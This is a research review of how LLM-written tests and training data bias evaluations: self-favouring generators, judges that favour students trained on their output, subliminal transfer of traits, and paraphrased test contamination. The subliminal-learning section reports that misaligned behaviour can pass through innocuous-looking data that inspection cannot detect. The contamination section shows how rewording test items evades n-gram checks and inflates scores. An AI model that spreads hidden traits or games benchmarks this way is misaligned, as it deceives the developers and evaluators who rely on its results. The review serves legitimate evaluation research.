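Xu and colleagues trace the writing bias to repetition. A model with a poor command of a language repeats a few patterns, which differ from model to model. The researchers measured how much each text's short character sequences overlapped with those in the five most similar texts by each model. Gemini's Bemba texts scored 35.8 against its own other texts, 32.7 against GPT-4.1's and 32.0 against Claude's. The gaps are small, but for all three models, texts were most similar to others by the same model, even across different topics.

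Some texts broke down into repetition, with at least ten repeated four-word sequences in 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, ends with the same word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation replaced the repetition with "carrying out various other activities". Gemini was slightly better than the others at such repairs, producing clean translations of 9.6% of its own broken Aymara texts, compared with 5.8% for each of the other two models. But Claude had the largest overall bias, even though it wrote no broken texts.

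The models also seem to avoid texts that they cannot translate. When Gemini had to supply its own translation along with each Bemba text, its error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The scores for GPT-4.1 (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89) fell much less. But self-bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts, so avoidance cannot fully explain it.

If repetition causes the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues picked the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts. With MetricX-QE as the grader, the bias was smaller on the varied texts for all three models, and Claude's went from −0.205 on the repetitive texts to 0.045 on the varied ones. When the models graded their own tests, the choice of texts made less difference for Claude (−0.685 to −0.600) and almost none for GPT-4.1 (−0.280 to −0.265). Filtering for variety therefore does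 little to reduce bias that comes from the grader, and it requires generating four times as many texts as the test will use.

Self-bias was also much weaker when the models wrote in English. Claude's was −0.62 for translation from Bemba into English and 0.14 in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini's bias was −0.385 with questions in Bemba and −0.018 with questions in English. But GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, so writing in a familiar language does not always weaken self-bias.

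Translation between widely used languages reveals little about self-bias because the models are all so good at it. For Chinese to English, Gemini gave the three models average scores between 5.998 and 6 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but there is so little room for differences that it is unclear whether self-bias has nearly disappeared or is only hidden.

### Using a human-made test as the standard

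Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, avoid relying on other models' opinions by comparing a model's result on its own test with its result on a human-made one. Since the two tests may differ in difficulty, they first divide the model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

R(M, test) = accuracy of M / average accuracy of the reference models

B(M) = R(M, test written by M) − R(M, human-made test)

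Suppose a model scores 66% on the test it wrote, where the reference models average 60%, and 70% on the human-made test, where the reference models also average 70%. Dividing its score by the reference average gives 1.10 on its own test and 1.00 on the human-made one, so its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. In this formula, unlike in Xu's, a positive value means the test favours the model that wrote it.

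Yuan and colleagues tested seven generators, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The average self-bias was 0.103 in maths, measured against the MATH benchmark, and 0.058 in language understanding, measured against MMLU-Pro. To find the causes, they changed one part of a test at a time. They used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators to produce new wording or answers for the generated questions.

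| Possible cause | Test used to isolate it | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Human questions and answers, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Mistakes in the answer key | Human questions, answered by the model | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| All three together | The model's own test | 0.103 | 0.058 |

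The separate effects add up to more than the total, so they probably overlap, but mistakes in the answer key clearly matter most. For example, suppose the right answer to a question is 8, but one model answers 7 nine times in ten and 8 otherwise. If this model writes the key and later takes the test, its two answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A better model that answers 8 nine times in ten and 7 otherwise matches the key with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The better model gets the lower score because it rarely makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the key.

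Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For T models, let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives the answer y. On average, models that write their own keys gain

(1/(2T²)) · Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

compared with a key whose author is chosen at random from all T models. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer alike. For the two models above, the gain is 0.32.

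A key computed by code, as in RandomWorld, removes this cause, provided the code is right.

A human-made test is also an imperfect standard. Yuan and colleagues checked for contamination and flagged two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro, including GPT-4o. If a model was trained on the human-made questions, its score on them is too high and its self-bias looks too small. The inflated score also raises the reference average, which makes the other models' self-bias look too large.

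### Telling bias from difficulty

A large gap between a model's scores on two generated tests can be misleading if the scores aren't corrected for difficulty. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.951 out of 1 for finding the relevant information in data written by GPT-5-mini, but only 0.564 in data written by Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was the only model tested in this comparison, so Claude's data may simply have been harder for any model.

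*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) reports such a case. The test measures how well judge models recognize flawed answers, and the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 200 of the flawed answers that GPT-4o had written. All seven judges did worse on Claude's versions, by an average of 17.8 points, although GPT-4o had rated the flaws in both sets about equally subtle.

The same caution applies to graders. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge may be right to score its own answers higher if the other models' answers are worse.

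A better design has two generators write versions of the same test and compares how the scores change:

advantage = (F_own − F_other) − (N_own − N_other)

F is the average score of models from the author's family, N is the average score of all other models, and the subscripts show which generator wrote the test. If one version is harder for everyone, both brackets change equally and the difference between them stays the same.

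*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) used this design to check a benchmark written by Qwen-Plus. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 300 new questions from the same source texts. The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on the Qwen questions than on the Claude questions, while the ten other models scored 0.5 points higher. Relative to the other models, the Qwen models' advantage on the Qwen questions was −2.6 points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 1.1), so any benefit to them was probably about one point at most. Using source texts that contained the answers may have limited the bias, because the generator did not have to rely on its own knowledge for the answer key.

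A Kimi model wrote the benchmark in *Synthetic Hospital* (2026). GPT 5.3 then rewrote the notes for 100 simulated patients without changing the correct answers. The ranking of models barely changed, and GPT 5.3 did worse on its own version than on the original.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a large bias in English towards the model that wrote the test. The test shows a model two conversations, one with a deliberate flaw, and asks it to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the original test and ranked second of 21 models on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 models was almost the same on both tests, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The second version had only 107 usable pairs of conversations, so the exact ranks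 are uncertain, but each of the two models ranked higher on the version it wrote. A model may find it easier to recognize a flaw that it would have written itself.

Other studies compared scores on each family's questions without fully separating bias from difficulty. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write difficult questions about software versions, and used code to set the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on its own family's questions than on those from the other two, but the gap was not statistically significant. Gemini scored significantly lower on its own questions, by 14 points. Both results could arise without bias if Gemini wrote the hardest questions, because these would lower GPT-4.1's score on other families' questions and Gemini's score on its own. *BenchBench* (Zheng et al.) made a similar comparison and found effects that were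 modest overall and not always positive.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first place on a test written by GPT-4o as evidence against bias. But a model can gain from writing a test and still not come first. A lead for the generator's family doesn't prove bias either, since its models may simply be better. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the generator's family scored higher overall but had no reliable extra advantage on the tasks where the generator had the most influence.

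Choosing questions for their difficulty can reverse the bias. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, kept grammar questions that had tricked a panel of models from five companies. It then examined the questions that would have qualified without a given company's model. On these, models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI gained more than other companies' models did, so the original selection had lowered their scores. A developer who has a model write questions and keeps only the ones it fails may disadvantage that model in the same way.

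### Mixing several generators

The simplest remedy is to exclude the model that wrote the test, and any related models, from the comparison. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, all three test-writing models produced the same ranking of three weaker open models translating from Bemba: Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. GPT-4.1 placed Qwen somewhat lower than the other two did, without changing the order. The open models' average ranks were about 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4, far enough apart that a modest bias would not have reversed them. A strong model can therefore be useful for writing tests of much weaker ones, although Xu and colleagues had no human rankings to confirm the order.

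When the strongest models are themselves being tested, a developer can have several of them write the questions. In Yuan and colleagues' correction, these models first pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and reconsider their own answers after seeing the others' answers. The method then combines their tests into one of the original size. The table shows the average self-bias after each stage, with the correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made tests in brackets. The starting values differ from the earlier ones because this experiment used a larger pool of reference models.

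| Stage | Maths | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 (0.79) | 0.080 (0.68) | 0.110 (0.65) |
| Corrected questions and answers | 0.100 (0.84) | 0.052 (0.71) | 0.093 (0.66) |
| Equal mix of generators | 0.022 (0.92) | 0.008 (0.80) | 0.018 (0.78) |
| Weighted mix | 0.014 (0.94) | 0.001 (0.83) | 0.005 (0.81) |

Most of the improvement comes from mixing generators, and much of that is dilution. With three generators, each model wrote only a third of the test, so a bias of 0.100 in maths should fall to about 0.033, and the measured value was 0.031. With seven, dilution alone would leave 0.014, and the measured value was 0.008. Mixing does less to improve the questions. After correction, o3-mini still judged about 11% of the answers in the keys to be wrong, compared with 12% before.

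The weighting adds a smaller gain. Since a developer usually has no human-made test to compare with, the method gives more weight to a generator whose test produces results similar to those of the whole mix. It then recalculates the mix and repeats until the weights settle. Weighting works better with more generators, and with three it reduced the bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. Because the weights depend on agreement rather than accuracy, the method could give more weight to generators that share a bias if they are the majority.

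Another option is to use every generator's tasks but leave out those from a model's own family when calculating its score. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of tool use, models did only 0.5 points better on average on tasks from their own family. That small average does not rule out a problem, because results varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its family's tasks in all three attempts, compared with 46.4% of the others, while two other models did nearly 20 points worse on their own family's tasks. Without its family's tasks, GLM-5.1's score drops from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the model in third place. However, each family is then scored on a different set of tasks, and these sets may not be equally hard.

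Yuan and colleagues estimate that their full method uses about 30% more tokens than ordinary test generation. The developer also needs access to several capable models and has to check each one's work. A less demanding precaution is to have a second model write a small parallel version, such as the 300 questions in *IndustrialKnowEval*, and check whether the ranking changes. Neither approach is easy in the languages where self-bias was strongest. The three open models in Xu's preliminary experiments failed to write good enough texts in those languages, so a developer may have few generators to choose from.

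## What a student inherits from the model that wrote its data

A developer can remove a model's advantage on its own test by leaving it out of the comparison, but the model can still affect the result through a student that learned from its answers. Suppose GPT-4o writes 30,000 answers, a small open model trains on them, and GPT-4o then compares the small model's answers with another model's. The student has picked up GPT-4o's writing style, and GPT-4o may rate its answers higher for that style even when they are no better. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name.

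Their definition compares two judges of equal ability, one related to the generator and one not. Preference leakage occurs if the related judge scores the student higher than the unrelated judge does because of features the student took from the generator, such as style, format or wording. A judge and generator are related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or if they belong to the same family. Models in the same family, such as two versions of GPT, usually share a design and much of their training data.

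### Measuring leakage with two students

Li and colleagues train two copies of one base model, each on a different generator's answers, and have both generators judge the two students against each other. WR(i, j) is the share of comparisons that generator i's student wins when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

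where AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2 is the average win rate of generator i's student under the two judges. One pair of students, both based on Mistral-7B, had these results on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Averaged over the two judges, GPT-4o's student wins 45.95% of the time and Gemini's student wins 54.05%. Each teacher gives its own student a win rate 9.15 points above that student's average, which is 19.9% higher in relative terms for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% higher for Gemini's. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%. When the averages are near 50%, as here, the score is close to the difference between the two judges' win rates for the same student (18.3 points).

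The score measures how far the judges disagree in favour of their own students, but it doesn't show which of them is biased. If people agreed exactly with GPT-4o's verdicts, the score would still be 18.4%, and all of it would come from Gemini's bias. To find out which judges were biased, three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Measured against the annotators' judgments, Gemini favoured its own students the most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3.3. This order is tentative, because a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about ten points on each win rate.

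### How large the effect is

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The students were versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B that had not been trained to follow instructions and so were less likely to have picked up another model's style. Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the average leakage score over AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones.

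| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The paper calls the problem widespread, and four of the six pairs support this. The three largest scores all involve Gemini, which is consistent with the annotators' judgments. GPT-4o and Llama show almost no leakage, possibly because they write alike and neither model's style is closer to its own student's than to the other's. Small differences in the table mean little, since rewording the judges' instructions changed one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

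Leakage weakens as the relation between generator and judge becomes more distant. These scores are for Mistral students, with GPT and Gemini models as the judges:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
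| Same family, older generation (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

In the inheritance experiments, a model trained on output from GPT-4o or Gemini wrote answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral was trained on those answers. None of the new student's training data came directly from GPT-4o or Gemini, yet the bias was nearly as strong as with direct training. The last row may understate the effect of belonging to the same model family, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and a judge that often picks at random will show little bias of any kind.

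Mixing in other data reduces leakage but does not remove it. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the related generator's share between 10% and 70%, filling the rest with human-written answers or answers from many other models. The leakage score rose with that share, and they found no threshold below which leakage vanished.

The training method matters more. The 23.6% score comes from supervised fine-tuning on the generator's text. The score was 5.2% with direct preference optimization, where the student wrote two answers to each prompt and the generator only chose the better one. It was −2.7% when the student saw four of the generator's answers as examples in the prompt but was not trained on them. So the bias seems to become large only when a student is trained to copy the generator's text.

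Smaller students tended to show more leakage, though not consistently. The score was 31.1% for a Qwen2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters, 35.4% for one with 3 billion and 27.9% for one with 14 billion. The researchers suggest that small models learn surface features more readily than content.

### Judges do not recognize their students

Judges favour their own students' answers but cannot reliably identify them. Li and colleagues asked each judge which of two answers came from its own student. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Llama's result is so far below chance that it may have noticed a difference and attributed it to the wrong student. A small classifier trained to tell three students apart identified which one had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers do differ recognizably. The judges respond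 to these differences without being able to name their source, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help.

Style accounts for part of the mark that a student inherits. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format instead lowered it to 9.8%, and changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%. More than half of the leakage remained in each case. It could come from features that the rewriting missed, or from choices about content, such as which points an answer covers.

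Simple remedies did little to reduce the judge's bias towards related answers on a set of comparisons that people had already judged. The bias was measured as how much more often the judge wrongly favoured a related answer than wrongly rejected one. It was 17.8 points with no remedy, 18.3 after the researchers told the judge to be impartial, 18.7 with paraphrasing, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The best method estimated the bias from similar comparisons with known human verdicts and subtracted it, which left 7.3 points. A developer who has those verdicts could also use them to evaluate the student directly.

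### When GPT-4o writes the data and grades the result

Many projects in 2024 and 2025 used a GPT model both to write the training data and to judge the student, because it was the strongest model available for each role. In the Mistral example, a developer choosing between GPT-4o and Gemini as a source of training data would pick GPT-4o if GPT-4o were the judge (55.1% to 44.9%) and Gemini if Gemini were the judge (63.2% to 36.8%). The same bias can make a student's improvement from training look larger than it is, since training moves the student towards the judge's style.

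Preference leakage differs from contamination because it can occur even if the student has never seen a test question or an equivalent one. Writing new test questions or deleting test questions from the training data therefore doesn't prevent it. Replacing the judge helps tell the two problems apart. A student that has memorized the answers will usually score well with any competent grader, whereas preference leakage should shrink when the new judge is unrelated.

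Leakage was lowest for maths questions and higher for writing and programming, where scores depend more on the judge's taste. A database check like the one in τ-bench does not measure style, so a student gains nothing there from sounding like GPT-4o.

Evidence from public leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 as a judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than LMArena did, where people vote. The Vicuna models were trained on GPT models' answers, but three related models are too few to establish that this caused the difference.

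A rule that bars judges from the student's own company would not prevent preference leakage. *CoEval* (2026) uses such a rule and presents it as removing family bias by design. The rule does stop a model from scoring its own family. But Mistral and Alibaba built the students in the experiments above, so the rule would have allowed GPT-4o to judge them. It would also have to bar judges from the companies whose models wrote the training data, and most developers do not disclose those companies.

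### Grading again with an unrelated judge

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that coaches dental hygiene students for leakage, where a judge favours models trained on a related model's data. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 scenarios with feedback, and the researchers trained two base models on sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three open models from other families graded the results. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured models trained on Claude Sonnet 5's data, the gap between its scores and GPT-6.1 Sol's should widen as the amount of that data increased. No judge met the researchers' criterion for such a bias.

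Comparing only Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol on correctness would have given a misleading impression of favouritism. Claude's raw correctness scores for one student averaged 0.880 and GPT-6.1 Sol's averaged 0.730, but two of the open judges, neither related to Claude, gave 0.927 and 0.950. On faithfulness to the scenario, GPT-6.1 Sol gave higher scores than Claude.

The result is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears. Even the smallest training set was written entirely by Claude, so the students may have already learned its style from that set, leaving little further increase to detect. No student was trained on another model's data. For correctness and completeness, every judge compared the student's answer with Claude's, so even GPT-6.1 Sol, an unrelated judge, was partly measuring resemblance to Claude and was not fully independent. DeShong and colleagues call their findings preliminary,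 and no dental expert has graded the answers.

Other projects that repeated their grading with a different judge got mixed results. *User as Code* (2026) tested memory systems that all used Gemini 3 Flash to write their answers, and used the same model to judge them. Claude Opus 4.7 then regraded all 7,700 answers. Agreement on one of the two benchmarks was almost perfect (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.89 and 0.97), and the main rankings held. But because Gemini wrote the answers for every system, any bias towards its style would have helped them all. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate a user's needs, the choice of judge changed the winner. GPT-5.5 came first with GPT-5.4 as judge, while judges from Anthropic and Moonshot both put Qwen3.5-397B first on a sample of 50 dialogues.

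A judge's bias can also leave rankings largely unchanged. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score 25 agent configurations on τ²-bench. They measured a same-family advantage of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, yet the two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.92. The agents ranged from weak to very strong, and a bias of that size rarely changes the order of agents that differ greatly. Among pairs of nearly equal agents, Claude gave the higher score to the one that completed fewer tasks 31% of the time.

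Agreement between unrelated judges is therefore good evidence that a result doesn't depend on one judge's taste, but it doesn't establish that the result is right. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), models may agree because they reasoned independently, because they trained on the same test questions, or because their training pipelines had a common source, and agreement alone can't show which. *GAUGE* contains an example of shared error. Three people rated how satisfying 150 conversations were, and the ratings of both judge models correlated with theirs at about 0.83 to 0.85. But the agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations that people rated as satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. A judge that could see the agent's tool calls and the goal did much better, which suggests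 that giving a judge more evidence can help more than adding another judge.

### Traits in data that look unrelated

A careful reader might notice that a student's training data all sounds like GPT-4o. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of that work. The design has four steps:

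1. An instruction gives a model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, and a filter removes any output that contains more than correctly formatted numbers.
3. A fresh copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls.
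4. The researchers ask this student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student that trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction.

The owl student names owls more often than the control does. Cloud's team reported the same kind of transfer for misaligned behaviour, and also when the training data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers. The replication confirmed the general result for animals and extended it to politicians. A Qwen2.5-7B student whose teacher admired Donald Trump named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

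Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. In a simplified version, both start from weights θ₀ and the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. For a small Δ, the teacher's output on some input differs from the student's by JΔ, where J is the matrix of how strongly each weight affects the output. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

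Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, regardless of the input's topic. This argument no longer applies if the student starts from different weights than the teacher.

### How much depends on a shared base model

Later work mostly finds strong transfer between copies of the same model and weak or no transfer between different models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama 3.1 student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skills can transfer as well as preferences. A Qwen3.6 teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions,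 and training on those answers raised another copy's letter-counting accuracy from about 27% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron student trained on the same teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models with public training histories. It counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows the median increase among those students only.

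| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these counts are well above chance, so transfer does not require a shared base model. But sharing one makes the effect much larger, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

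Preferences can also pass between different models, which matters for developers. Tang and colleagues found that this happened in 26 of 30 pairings when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. In that setting, preferences did not consistently transfer better between copies of the same model. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, which is much closer to ordinary training data than number sequences are.

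The effect is also unreliable. In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral-8B picked up almost nothing from its teacher, and some Qwen students named their teacher's favourite animal less often than the control did. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a trait transfers poorly if researchers cannot induce it by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Researchers could not induce preferences for raccoons or frogs this way, and those preferences transferred poorly.

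*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. In its experiments, transfer was strongest when the addition was of intermediate size, and disappeared when all the weights were trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training, and in 12.9% without it. Tang's team did get transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Because transfer depends on the prompt, a developer could test a student, find nothing, and then see the trait appear in a product that uses a different prompt.

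### What reading the data can miss

Reading generated data will still catch wrong answers, broken tasks and a conspicuous style, but it cannot rule out subliminal transfer, because no single item contains anything objectionable. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sequence from the teacher above a random ordinary one, was 0.53, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that the two sets are not meaningfully separable. A student still learned something from the difference, which is possible because a signal too weak to identify one sequence can add up over 10,000 of them.

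Tang and colleagues found part of that signal in how often each number appears. They replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws that matched only the biased teacher's frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Comparing statistics for the whole dataset with those for similar data from an unbiased model might therefore reveal some biases that people miss when reading the data, provided the developer has such data.

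When a developer trains a Qwen student on GPT-4o's text, preference leakage is the better-established risk because it doesn't require a shared base model. Subliminal transfer is a greater concern when a model trains on its own output or that of a fine-tuned copy, as happens when each student becomes the next generator. A record of which model wrote the data, what that model was trained on and what instructions it was given makes both risks easier to assess. The developer can also train a control student on data from the unmodified model and compare the two students' behavior, including on subjects absent from the training data.

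## How test content enters generated training data

A student can also pick up test questions from its generator, even if the developer never copied one into the training data. This contamination is hard to find because a generator usually rewords what it passes on.

### From a benchmark to a training set

Test content enters generated data most directly through the generator's memory. OpenAI found signs of memorization when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django had probably added this parameter around version 4.1.

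OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw details out of each model. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one published case, Gemini did this from the task's ID alone. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so the models may have memorized a few tasks or most of them. On SWE-bench Pro, such cases were much rarer, and no model produced a complete fix word for word.

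These results show what models have memorized, but not whether memorized fixes appear in the data they generate. A model that can reproduce a fix on request might also do so when a developer asks it for coding exercises based on Django.

Developers can also put test content into the prompt. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way for test items to enter a training corpus. Using only a benchmark's training questions reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because some of them may closely match test questions. For example, the MATH test set includes a question about how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and the training set includes one about how many are divisible by 11. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*,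 found reworded versions of 79 of the 5,000 MATH test questions in the benchmark's training set.

A benchmark and a training set may also share a source. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) gives examples from Codeforces, a programming competition site. In one test problem, a character named Tina wants to shrink a square grid of zeros and ones by a factor of k. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model, includes a problem with the same character, grid and size limits in slightly different words. Someone evidently reworded the original, probably with a model.

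Finally, a generator can write a test question without having seen the test. One of the 164 short Python exercises in the HumanEval benchmark asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca, a training set written by an older OpenAI model, includes an exercise that asks for the same function. The exercise is so common that the generator could have learned it from another source. The student gets the same practice whether or not the generator had seen the test, so a developer has to check the finished data as well as the prompts.

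### Why a paraphrase passes the usual check

Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve a test item. Their examples include this pair, with the solutions simplified here. The test item comes from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises.

```
TEST ITEM: flatten a nested list

    put the list on a stack
    until the stack is empty:
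        take the last element off the top list
        if it is a list, put it on the stack
        otherwise add it to the result
    reverse the result

TRAINING ITEM: return all the integers in a nested list, in order

    for each element:
        if it is a list, flatten it in the same way
        otherwise add it to the result
```

Both programs turn [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], but they have little text in common.

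The usual check is n-gram overlap, which looks for a run of n consecutive words, or pieces of words, that appears in both the training item and the test item. OpenAI used runs of 13 for GPT-3, and the developers of K2-Horizon use 8. The check is fast and finds copies well, but it misses reworded items. Yang and colleagues give the example of a school maths problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. The reworded version keeps the numbers and the answer, but the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the text changes in the same way. The longest run the two versions share is four words, such as "muffins for her friends", so even a check for runs of five words would find nothing.

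Checking for shorter matching runs would catch more paraphrases but also flag more unrelated text. Even a 10-gram check can produce false positives, for example when two different algebra questions have the same list of true-or-false options.

Embedding search compares meaning instead. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, the lists of numbers a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

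A similarity threshold is hard to choose. In Yang's tests, a threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to find the training items most similar to each test item, then had a strong model such as GPT-4 judge each pair.

They compared the methods on three MMLU subjects, with 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs in each test. The F1 score in the table is 1 if a method finds every reworded pair without a false alarm, and 0 if it finds none.

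| Method | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gram overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, ordinary model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embeddings, then a judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

Random pairs are easy to reject, but a real training set contains many questions that resemble a test item without duplicating it, so all of these methods would probably raise more false alarms in practice.

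Yang and colleagues tested how much reworded questions could raise a score by having a model reword each test question until the overlap check no longer flagged it. After training on the reworded questions, Llama 2 13B went from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, the source of the problem about Janet. These are extreme cases because the model trained on a version of the entire test, but an ordinary pipeline can do something similar by accident. If a developer has a model reword data for variety and then deletes whatever an n-gram check flags, any test questions the check misses stay in the training data.

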